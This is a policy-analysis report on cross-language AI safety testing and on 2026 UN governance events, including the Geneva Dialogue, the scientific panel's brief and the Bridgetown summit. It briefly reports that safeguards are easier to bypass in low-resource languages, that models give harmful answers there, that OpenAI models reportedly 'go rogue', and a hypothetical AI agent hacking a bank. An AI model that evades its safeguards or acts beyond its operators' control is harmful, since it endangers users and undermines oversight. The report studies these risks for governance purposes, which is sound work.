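A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders agree on 80% of answers and would have agreed on 44% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human graders on 3,000 answers. In the African study, GPT-4.1 and the native speakers agreed on 65% of answers overall. That figure is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance, so it represents much weaker agreement than a kappa of 0.64.

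None of these projects appears to have published a full budget. Azime and colleagues paid their participants more than the average daily wage in each country, with support from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. Labelling 2,000 prompts three times each takes 100 hours per language, assuming one minute per label and not counting the time to check translations or label the type of harm. Grading the answers was expensive enough that the team limited this part of the study to ten models. The safety institutes' joint test has 46 named contributors.

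Testing an AI model in one language should cost far less than most of what regional bodies have asked for, such as data centres or investment funds. A small government will find it harder to keep trained staff who can repeat the test whenever a developer releases a new model.

### Whether newer models will close the gap

Developers want customers in Lagos and Mumbai, so they have their own reasons to improve their models' Yoruba and Hindi. A government that spends two years on a test might be testing for a problem that developers have already fixed.

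The latest results support this objection for the best models. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol mark each model out of 100 for how well it handled safety and risk. Six of the ten models show the range:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
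| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |

A two-point gap is negligible, and developers have released newer models since. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna also come from the same company, which could bias the result. The safety institutes chose a grader from a different model family in their joint test to avoid this kind of bias.

The bottom half of the table is stronger evidence against the objection. Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B are small enough to run on modest hardware, so they are attractive to a clinic or school with little money and a poor internet connection. Llama 3.1 is old, but the other two are recent and have gaps almost as large. If only the best models become equally safe in every language, the remaining risk will fall mostly on people who can't afford them.

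Newer versions of a model do not always improve in every language. Akinode and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers in African languages fell from 23.5% for GPT-4o to 9.3% for GPT-5.2. But from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, that rate rose slightly, from 15.6% to 16.6%, even though the rate in English fell from 26.1% to 15.4%.

The results in Amharic were more worrying. On the locally written prompts, Grok 3 gave off-target answers half the time and harmful ones 13.1% of the time. Grok 4.3 understood more, and its off-target answers fell to 27.4%, but its harmful answers rose to 18.4%. A model's grasp of a language can evidently improve faster than its ability to refuse harmful requests in that language, making it temporarily more dangerous.

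Some of the progress also came from training models on examples in local languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes safety filters, which are small models that screen requests and answers, trained separately for ten Indian languages. They sorted safe requests from unsafe ones with 83.6% to 85.1% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the English filter. Azime and colleagues trained a small multilingual model on their own data, and its score for recognising unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. In both cases, someone first had to collect the examples. Material collected for a local test can therefore help to close the gap as well as measure it, provided that developers keep training and test prompts separate.

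### The UN panel's brief

The demand for local tests now has some scientific backing at the United Nations. On 22 November 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on capacity-building. The next day, the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown where testing in local conditions also came up.

UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, written by a network of UN staff, summarizes the panel's main findings. AI models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and their protections are easier to get around in some languages with little data. The panel does not recommend a single route for every country, and it does not think a country has to build frontier models to benefit from AI. It says countries need expertise, data, institutions and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and it points to tests developed with native speakers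 as a way for governments to see how a system performs in their own languages.

The panel's safety claim covers only "some" languages, which is about as much as the evidence supports, since a few models did better in African languages than in English. Its finding on performance has stronger support, because nearly every study that measured understanding found it worse outside English.

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, adds a more hopeful claim from the release. AI models perform far worse in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, yet over 1,000 of these languages "already have the foundations needed". Foundations are still a long way from a working safety test. The joint test and the African and Indian studies cover 32 languages besides English between them. Other researchers will have covered more, but hundreds of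 the panel's 1,000 probably have no safety test at all.

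## The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In a single resolution on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel behind that brief. The Dialogue is an annual meeting open to every government, and it first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. For six months beforehand, the UN asked governments, companies, universities and campaigners what they wanted from it. Governments put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs gave capacity-building much more weight than safety in their main conclusions from Geneva.

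### The Dialogue and the panel

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Under the terms in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, it lasts up to two days a year, is held alongside an existing UN conference in Geneva or New York, and covers only civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons. Two ambassadors chair it and write a summary. In 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Governments don't sign the summary, so they haven't promised to do anything in it, but the co-chairs could in theory include a proposal that a powerful state disliked.

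Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If all of them were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 states that had joined none of the seven earlier initiatives took part. Attending is easier than endorsing a text, but no AI summit had drawn nearly as many countries.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that they were selected from more than 2,600 applicants through an open call and independent review. Members come from all five UN regional groups, but the press release doesn't give the number from each, and all five would be represented even if Africa had only one member.

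The balance between developed and developing countries is clearer among the panel's co-chairs. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a June 2025 draft that required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel's first co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, fit this rule.

Negotiators also wanted the panel's report to be non-prescriptive. According to Tanner and colleagues, Bengio and Ressa kept to this in the first report, published on 1 July 2026, and argued that policy recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably protects the panel from governments that would reject its science to avoid its advice. But it leaves the job of turning the findings into policy to the Dialogue, which meets for two days a year. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more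 session, while the panel has a three-year remit.

### From submissions to clusters

Consultations began in January 2026 through thematic, regional and online meetings. On 18 March the co-chairs wrote to outside organisations asking for their priorities and proposals, according to South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, replied on 30 April, more than nine weeks before the meeting. This timetable was much better than the one for the New Delhi summit, where some organisers were still combining their findings in the week of the event.

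More than 1,500 written submissions arrived, and the organisers had a ready-made way to sort them. The General Assembly had listed seven themes in its resolution, and respondents could pick up to four of them on the form, which Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reproduces. For the discussions in Geneva, the organisers grouped the seven themes into four clusters:

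| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
| --- | --- |
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; interoperability of governance approaches |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

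Respondents could therefore add weight to existing themes but not introduce new ones. They had more freedom in an open question about what would make the first Dialogue a success, where answers were limited to 300 words. The third cluster paired safety with interoperability, which means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical. In Geneva, interoperability took up much of the time reserved for safety.

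### What the ranking can show

According to ITU's brief account of this split, only governments put capacity-building first. The theme of transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic implications. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. ITU's press release gives no full ranking by group and no ranking by region, so the results could be misread in several ways.

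The first problem is that respondents could tick more than one box. Suppose 100 governments answered, and 90 ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety. Capacity-building would come first, even though at least 78 governments ticked both. The real gap may be wider than in this example, but the ranking alone doesn't show its size.

The question was also about priorities for "active engagement by your entity". A ministry that runs training courses and has never tested a model might well therefore choose capacity-building, whatever it thinks about the dangers of AI.

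The result is also poor evidence of a split between North and South. The "governments" category includes countries from both, and even if every UN member had answered, governments would have sent less than 13% of the submissions. Campaigners for the Global South did not all focus on capacity building. Global Digital Justice Forum, which speaks for civil society groups in developing countries, included safety among its choices and cited growing evidence of harm in the International AI Safety Report.

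The safest conclusion is that governments as a group want skills and equipment somewhat more urgently than everyone else. That difference still matters a great deal because governments decide what the UN does next.

### What governments said about safety

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI took place on 7 July and lasted almost three hours. Its co-chairs were Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. After each of two panels, governments and other organisations took turns speaking for a few minutes each.

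According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, five governments from the Global South (Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia) spoke from the floor, as did five richer countries. Botswana, Togo, Oman and Iran were on the list but did not speak when the co-chairs called them. Austria and Bulgaria also missed their turns, so the problem wasn't limited to poor countries. However, two other UN meetings on digital technology were under way in Geneva that day, and a small delegation can't attend three meetings at once.

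Pakistan's delegate made the strongest case, objecting that a few states and firms set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, partly through national safety institutes in which most countries have no voice. The delegate wanted safety norms to come from the UN instead, and argued that the capacity to test AI is part of safety: "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." Ravindran's committee in India had made nearly the same argument.

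The other four had different emphases:

- Brazil asked for independent audits and wanted humans to keep the final say over decisions that affect access to things like credit, healthcare and jobs. Its delegate, Eugênio Garcia, defended each state's right to choose its own rules.
- South Africa was more worried about that right. Its delegate called the pursuit of digital sovereignty legitimate but warned that it could leave countries with incompatible rules.
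- Bangladesh went furthest on law, with a call for binding obligations alongside ethical standards. It also wanted sandboxes, where start-ups can try out products under a regulator's supervision.
- Ethiopia asked for common terms, compatible standards and continued dialogue under the UN. Its delegate argued that interoperability would mean little without narrowing the AI divide.

All of them wanted developing countries to help write the rules. None discussed biological weapons or the loss of control over advanced systems, and none asked for independent tests before a model's release, though France did. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and a speaker from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped run Singapore's second meeting, raised the dangers of autonomous agents.

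Costa Rica had the most practical proposal. Bogantes Zamora pointed out that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while the rest of the world managed 13. She argued that whoever has the computing power also decides which risks to measure and in which languages. Her answer was "minimal viable interoperability", a short list of things for governments to work on before the 2027 session:

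- shared terminology
- comparable classes of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that other countries can use
- methods for testing models in many languages

Even the first item is difficult. Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys described an attempt to use AI to match one set of rules to another. He said that "transparency" in an international ISO standard means that a model can be explained, while under the EU's AI Act it means having logs and other evidence. A company can therefore meet one requirement without meeting the other. Ahmed concluded that a shared vocabulary would not be enough, and that somebody would have to match the detailed controls under each principle.

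Japan's Yoichi Iida was more optimistic about this kind of work. Japan and its ASEAN colleagues, particularly Singapore, have been comparing the Hiroshima framework, a G7 reporting scheme for AI developers, with ASEAN's framework, and have found far more overlap than gaps. Overlap between two sets of voluntary principles is easy to find, though, and Ahmed's difficulties arose at a more detailed level.

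The Centre for Responsible AI in Chennai, whose proposal had become the Trusted AI Commons, asked for structured reporting of AI incidents. Its speaker, Geetha Raju, couldn't get a visa at such short notice, so a colleague read her statement. The colleague said this showed how hard it is for people from poorer countries to reach such meetings. The next AI summit will also be in Geneva.

At the end, each participant wrote one priority on a sticky note and left it at the door for the co-chairs. Finlay then gave five conclusions, on better evidence, a minimum baseline, interoperability, inclusion, and trust that people can verify. The conclusion on trust included independent testing, disclosure by companies and incident reporting, so the safety proposals were still under consideration at this stage.

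### The American and Chinese offers

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Washington's offer to other countries was in a different place. On 25 and 26 June it had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, the chip alliance that India had joined in February. China made its offer in Shanghai, at its annual World AI Conference, which opened ten days after the Dialogue ended. Tanner and colleagues describe both:

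| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main project | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Members | 24 signatories, including the EU | 29 countries signed the founding agreement |
| Related text | AI Opportunity Partnership, a pro-growth statement by 35 countries | Action plan on AI cooperation in eight areas |
| Benefits for partners | A place in supply chains, business deals and some grants | Cooperation on computing, open AI systems and security |
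| Approach to safety | Voluntary | Security governance is one of the eight areas |

The American offer is most useful to countries that already have something the chip industry needs. The first grants will fund up to three projects, at $1 million to $50 million each, to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals. The pilot is in Panama, whose canal can carry such shipments. A poor country with no such asset would get little from the offer except the statement on growth.

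China asks less of its partners, at least on paper, and offers governments that missed the early rounds of AI diplomacy a chance to be founding members of a new organisation. A Chinese government research academy also used the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva to invite organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. Of everything in the two offers, this invitation comes closest to what Pakistan wanted. But a ministry that relied on it would be using tests from one of the two countries whose models it most needs to check. Beijing also presents itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation while building its own organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai.

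Small countries don't seem to feel they must choose between Washington and the UN. El Salvador and Costa Rica both joined the US-led Pax Silica in June, about ten days before El Salvador's López opened the Dialogue and Costa Rica's Bogantes Zamora co-chaired its safety session. As Tanner and colleagues describe the American and Chinese offers, neither includes a say in how the two powers' companies test their models.

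The UN is also offering to help countries build AI capacity, though with much less money. In *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening session, Secretary-General António Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a new network on AI capacity-building. He also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and he called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

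The UN's existing help is scattered. On the second day, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 involved more than one body, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. An official in a small ministry would need some time to find the right one. The UN has put them in an online directory, which should make the search easier.

### Civil society's demands and the co-chairs' summary

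Three days before the meeting, two coalitions published a much angrier set of demands. In their Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, they argue that a few American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the South supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour. They wanted governments to:

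- end "AI extractivism", their name for this arrangement
- apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental law and means that all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it
- hold companies to account throughout the AI supply chain
- agree on fair rules for data
- invest in public computing power for the world

These are mainly demands about economic power. A company could meet all five and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Other submissions came closer to addressing safety. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines" around unacceptable uses. GPD (2026), a joint paper by a British digital rights group and Latin American and African organisations, also asked for red lines, and for real exchanges instead of a series of speeches. CCG and GNI (2026), a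 submission by the Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner, asked for dedicated capacity-building money for civic groups as well as governments.

On 31 July, before the co-chairs' summary came out, five coalitions listed what they thought it should include. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) suggests bans or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The proposals were more specific about severe risks than any of the five Global South governments had been in the safety session. The coalitions also wanted a precautionary approach to all AI development and clearer liability for companies.

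UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which López and Tammsaar saw governments and others starting to agree. They are AI's promise and wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. Here is how the main demands compare with them:

| Demand | In the four areas of agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Red lines | Absent |
| A precautionary approach | Weaker: weigh opportunities against risks |
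| Human rights law as the basis for governance | Partly: respect human rights throughout the AI life cycle |
| Greater duties for richer countries | "Sustained investment", but no word on who pays |
| Public computing power | Computing power is one of the divides, with a general call for access |
| Rules on data | Data is one of the divides |
| Liability for companies | Absent |
| An end to "AI extractivism" | Absent |

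The co-chairs accepted more of the coalitions' diagnosis than of their remedies. They agreed that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits from AI, but they did not name anyone who must act or pay. Red lines are the most striking loss, because many groups asked for them and Guterres had named them among his four priorities.

None of the four areas is about safety. Capacity-building, the governments' first choice, fills the second area and part of the first. The four areas omit both the independent testing and the incident reporting in Finlay's conclusions, probably because the co-chairs were looking for agreement. Few governments object to capacity-building until they have to pay for it, whereas common tests for frontier models would face Washington's opposition to global governance. The longer summary covers more than these four areas, but the recurring themes in CADE's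 *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* are much the same.

Child protection is the exception. The co-chairs singled out harm to children under human rights, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge on the first day. Companies that signed it would agree not to release a system that children can use unless it had child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Campaigners for wider testing before release may find this the easiest place to start, because almost no government wants to oppose child protection.

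Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety session, have since asked for more than the summary offers. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they write that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing frameworks, give the panel's evidence a formal route into the Dialogue, and set up a trust fund so that poorer participants can attend. The fund would cost the least of these and have the most certain effect, although it would not solve visa problems like Raju's.

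They have until the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to find governments that will take this up. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the session's co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea, which has its own AI safety institute, and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people.

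## The Caribbean: a university-led task force and the Bridgetown summit

Barbados, like Saint Kitts and Nevis, is a small Caribbean state with an unusual role in AI diplomacy. It has fewer than 300,000 people, and on 23 November 2026 it co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the United Nations. Four months earlier, a task force led by a university lecturer had published the Caribbean's first regional framework for AI. Both the framework and the summit's proposals cover skills, infrastructure and a say in the rules. But the summit's main proposal came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had begun promoting parts of it before the task force published its report.

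### The Caribbean AI Task Force

The task force belongs to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body based in Trinidad. The task force's 36 members spent about a year on their final report, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* (2026). The chair, Craig Ramlal, runs the AI Innovation Centre at the St Augustine campus of the University of the West Indies (UWI), a regional university. The CTU launched the report at the first Caribbean AI Forum, which it held with UWI on 23 and 24 July 2026.

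The campus had worked on AI for decades. Its engineering faculty held the Caribbean's first AI conference in 1989, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). The campus principal, Rose-Marie Belle Antoine, said she found out about this "well-kept secret" only a couple of years ago. Ramlal also knew the safety debate, having joined a researcher from Nairobi's ILINA Program on the panel of Brookings' webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) in February 2025.

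This is a good position for an academic who wants to influence policy because the CTU already works with the region's governments. But it is weaker than Ravindran's position in India because the Caribbean report needs a separate decision from each government instead of one ministry's approval.

The report makes seven recommendations. Several speakers at the launch made related arguments, including Nigel Cassimire, the CTU's deputy secretary-general, and the keynote speaker, Graeme Thomson, a founding member of World Digital Governance.

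| Subject of the recommendation | Related argument at the launch |
| --- | --- |
| AI governance | Ramlal: fragmented governance holds the region back, so countries should harmonise their policies |
| Digital infrastructure | Thomson: countries can build infrastructure and compatible digital services only together |
| Economic transformation | Ramlal: the region has too few AI companies of its own |
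| Skills development | Cassimire: training should keep talented people in the region |
| Climate resilience | Cassimire: AI should reduce the region's vulnerabilities |
| Public sector innovation | Cassimire: pilot projects need financing that lets them last and grow |
| A united Caribbean voice in global AI governance | Thomson: the region should be "rule makers, not rule takers" |

Safety is not one of the seven subjects, though it could come under governance, and Cassimire asked for governance that protects citizens and for standards that fit the region's scale. But the programme is mainly about economic development, like the African declaration from Kigali, with climate added because hurricanes affect so much of Caribbean life.

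### The case for acting together

Ramlal argues that Caribbean countries are too small to compete alone and must collaborate at least regionally to succeed. He blames limited investment, the emigration of skilled people, fragmented governance and the shortage of local companies.

Overseeing AI has fixed costs. Any government needs someone who can read a test report, a lawyer who understands the contracts, and a person to call when a system fails. It needs roughly the same team for 50,000 people as for five million, so the cost per person is about a hundred times higher in the smaller country. Emigration makes this worse, because a small ministry can lose its only AI specialist to a job in Toronto.

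The English-speaking Caribbean has about seven million people, slightly more than Singapore, but it lacks Singapore's money, testers and single government. Even if the region worked together, a dozen governments would have to agree on who pays and where the office goes. Thomson argued that cooperation exercises sovereignty "intelligently" rather than surrendering it. That addresses the objection about sovereignty but not how to fund the office.

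Ramlal's claim is most convincing for jobs that one team can do for everybody, such as testing a model in Caribbean creoles, drafting a standard contract or following a negotiation in Geneva. It is less convincing for creating AI companies, since Caribbean start-ups would still compete with much richer firms abroad.

### How Barbados and the UN prepared the summit

The summit grew out of a proposal by Guterres. On 22 September 2026 he asked the General Assembly to work toward a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Barbados summit followed two months later, and the local press had reported the plan by 31 October, in Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026). This left little time for anything like the six months of consultation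 before the July dialogue.

The UN did have some political momentum. Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, its envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The organisers then expected about 150 participants, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, industry leaders, members of the UN's scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

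More than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part in the summit, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. It is unclear how many of them travelled to Bridgetown. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

One part of the agenda dealt with the framework, and a round table covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The agenda did not include military uses of AI, but in a public conversation with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, Guterres warned that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

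The UN and Barbados planned calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated outcome. They probably had little choice, because governments would have needed months to agree on a text, and in his September speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times reported. Bargaining over the New Delhi declaration had left it without the words "safety" or "risk". The organisers in Bridgetown could use both words, but their call does not commit any government that attended.

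### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The summit's product is the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Press accounts attribute its parts to different people:

| Proposal | Attributed to |
| --- | --- |
| More investment in AI capacity in the Global South | The Call to Action |
| Talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks | Guterres, as "a call from Bridgetown" |
| Support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Participants, according to Mottley |
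| Stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, particularly in the Global South | Participants |
| Shared regional pools of AI chips | Participants |

The fullest account, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), names the document as the source of only the appeal for investment. That appeal is addressed to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations.

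Mottley argues that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. India's guidelines and Pakistan's delegate in Geneva had made similar arguments. This is a good argument for paying people to test systems and respond to failures, but it doesn't justify spending on AI adoption in general. A ministry could spend the money on chatbots for tourists, for example, and more investment in AI capacity does not automatically make anyone safer.

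This protective capacity is uneven. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, the specialists who deal with events such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. There are more than three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, but the gap per country is still over twenty to one. The comparison is also of little use for judging the Caribbean, because Barbados and several of its neighbours count as high-income. They are short of specialists mainly because they are small, so a fund that sorted countries by income alone could pass them over.

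Smith argued instead for urgency in spreading AI, especially in the Global South, though he conceded that it was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety". His company, Microsoft, sells AI and so has a financial interest in its spread. Guterres said that models cannot develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety.

### The risk management framework

Guterres called the framework a "common foundation for AI safety", and allAfrica lists its six parts. His other speeches that week add some detail.

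1. Shared safety measures. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments would first have to agree on which systems count as frontier, and the answer changes every few months.

2. Common approaches to testing. In Bridgetown he wanted comparable evaluations and common terminology, reports EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A test result from Singapore would then mean something to an official in Barbados who can't repeat the test.

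3. Clear safeguards and standards. Guterres linked safeguards to the risks that the tests reveal. A framework of this kind would have to specify what a developer does after a bad result, for instance whether it delays the release.

4. Basic transparency requirements. He asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another's failures.

5. Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. This is the most demanding part, because the evaluator needs access that only the developer can give.

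6. Support for every country to put the rest into practice. Without money for staff and equipment, the other parts would help mainly the governments that already test models.

It is uncertain how binding the framework would be. Guterres spoke of requirements and oversight, but Gill had said it was neither a treaty nor regulation, but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. The American standards agency NIST published a voluntary guide with almost the same name in 2023. If the UN produces something similar, a small ministry would get a free and respectable template but no power over a company in California. The fifth part would then depend on developers volunteering for it, or on the few governments that can compel them.

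Reports of the timetable also differ. Xinhua reports that Guterres urged governments to develop the framework within a year, which means by November 2027, but allAfrica quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions". Governments took about eleven months just to turn their promise of a scientific panel and a dialogue into a resolution, and neither body can tell a company what to do. So a year for the framework is optimistic, unless governments settle for a short list of definitions and reporting forms. Guterres won't be there to push them, since he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

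### Shared chips and a global fund

Most small countries have little computing power for AI. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country access to a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work.

Pooling makes sense because computing clusters are expensive and one small country would leave its own idle most of the time. Suppose a university on one island needed a cluster for 5% of the year. Fifteen such users could share it at one-fifteenth of the cost each and keep it busy for up to 75% of the year, but only if they needed it at different times. Everyone in the region might want it during the same hurricane or cyberattack, so the members would need rules on who gets priority, and probably a second site in case the storm hits the first.

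The pool's usefulness for safety would depend on the model. With their own GPUs, researchers could run a downloadable model, test it in a Caribbean creole and retrain it on local examples. The strongest models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run on the companies' machines, so testing them depends more on permission and paid access than on chips. A regional pool would also be far too small to train a frontier model. According to Xinhua, Mottley wants every country to be able to build and test AI as well as use it, but for Barbados, testing and using AI are much more realistic than building it at the frontier.

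Money for training and equipment could come from the global fund that Guterres has proposed. Part of the structure already exists. In July he announced more than 20 nominations for the UN's capacity-building network, and by November it had 27 centres of excellence in five regions. The network could tell the fund where to spend money, but Xinhua's account of his call for the fund mentions no sum or donor. Announcing a sum wouldn't guarantee the money either, as the $60 billion African fund shows.

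### Liability and the off switch

Mottley's own demands were more pointed than the call. In an interview, she agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said the power to stop "has to be a condition of the sale".

The two demands address different problems. A condition of sale gives the buyer power over a system it has bought, but the agent that attacks a bank may belong to somebody else entirely. Whether an off switch works depends on where the model runs and who is using it:

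| Situation | What Barbados could do | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ministry stops trusting a model it pays for | Switch it off under the contract | Services that rely on the model stop too |
| People in Barbados misuse a foreign company's model | Have the company or local internet providers block it | Users can get around a block, and hospitals and banks may lose a tool they need |
| Someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer | Find and seize the computer | The developer cannot switch off the copy |
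| An agent abroad attacks a Barbadian bank | Ask the company or a foreign government to stop it | The agent doesn't need access from Barbados |

In the first case, Barbados could enforce the switch on its own by writing it into its contracts. The switch would not work in the last case, which is the one the interviewer asked about. Even Washington lacked a quick way to turn off dangerous AI tools in July 2026. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that American lawmakers were still seeking the power to order this. If they succeed, asking Washington to use that power may help Barbados more than any switch of its own.

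Liability is slower but covers more cases. A court in Barbados could order a foreign company to pay if the law allowed it and the bank could prove whose agent caused the loss. Collecting the money might take a second case in the country where the company keeps its assets. Incident reports and records from the developer would help with proof, so a small state has a direct interest in the framework's transparency rules.

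The threat in Mottley's bank example is not yet an emergency. In early November, financial regulators in Barbados found no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk to the country's financial system, according to *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026). They urged closer monitoring of how the sector uses AI. Their finding concerns the financial system as a whole, and an attack on a single bank could still cost its customers a lot.

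The other obstacle is Barbados's weak bargaining power. If it insisted on strict terms, a developer could refuse to sell there and lose little revenue. Mottley said that the horse had "already bolted" and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Ramlal's point about scale applies more clearly here than to most of the task force's own subjects. A standard contract for every Caribbean government would be harder to refuse than one for Barbados alone, and it would need no treaty with Washington. Help from larger markets would matter even more. Macron argued in the video message that companies should have to accept the principles of a French declaration on AI security before they can enter a market. If the EU imposed such a condition, Barbados could copy the wording and expect companies to be ready to meet it.

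### The task force's influence on the summit

The two Caribbean efforts took place within four months of each other, and some of their proposals match. The third column gives an alternative explanation for each match.

| Task force recommendation | Closest match in Bridgetown | Another likely source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance | The risk management framework | Guterres's proposal in September |
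| Digital infrastructure | Regional GPU pools | Similar requests elsewhere, such as the Kigali declaration's regional data centres |
| Economic transformation | No specific proposal | |
| Skills development | Investment in capacity, and the global fund | Guterres's plan for a fund, which he mentioned in July |
| Climate resilience | Weather forecasting, as a benefit of AI in Guterres's speech | A common example in UN speeches |
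| Public sector innovation | Health and education, also as benefits | The same |
| A united Caribbean voice | Barbados as co-host | Mottley's own diplomacy |

The similarities in the table do not show that the task force had any influence. Neither of Xinhua's two reports from Bridgetown mentions the task force, and the matches are mostly on subjects that nearly every developing country raises. The timing also makes influence on the framework less likely. In early July, about two weeks before the task force's launch, Guterres told delegates in Geneva that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The task force had been working throughout the previous year, so its members may have shared ideas with UN officials or Mottley's staff before the launch, but there is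 no public evidence that they did.

The regional GPU pools are the most likely example of Caribbean influence, because Ramlal recommends that small countries share equipment. But the phrase "regional pools" could apply equally well to West Africa or the Pacific.

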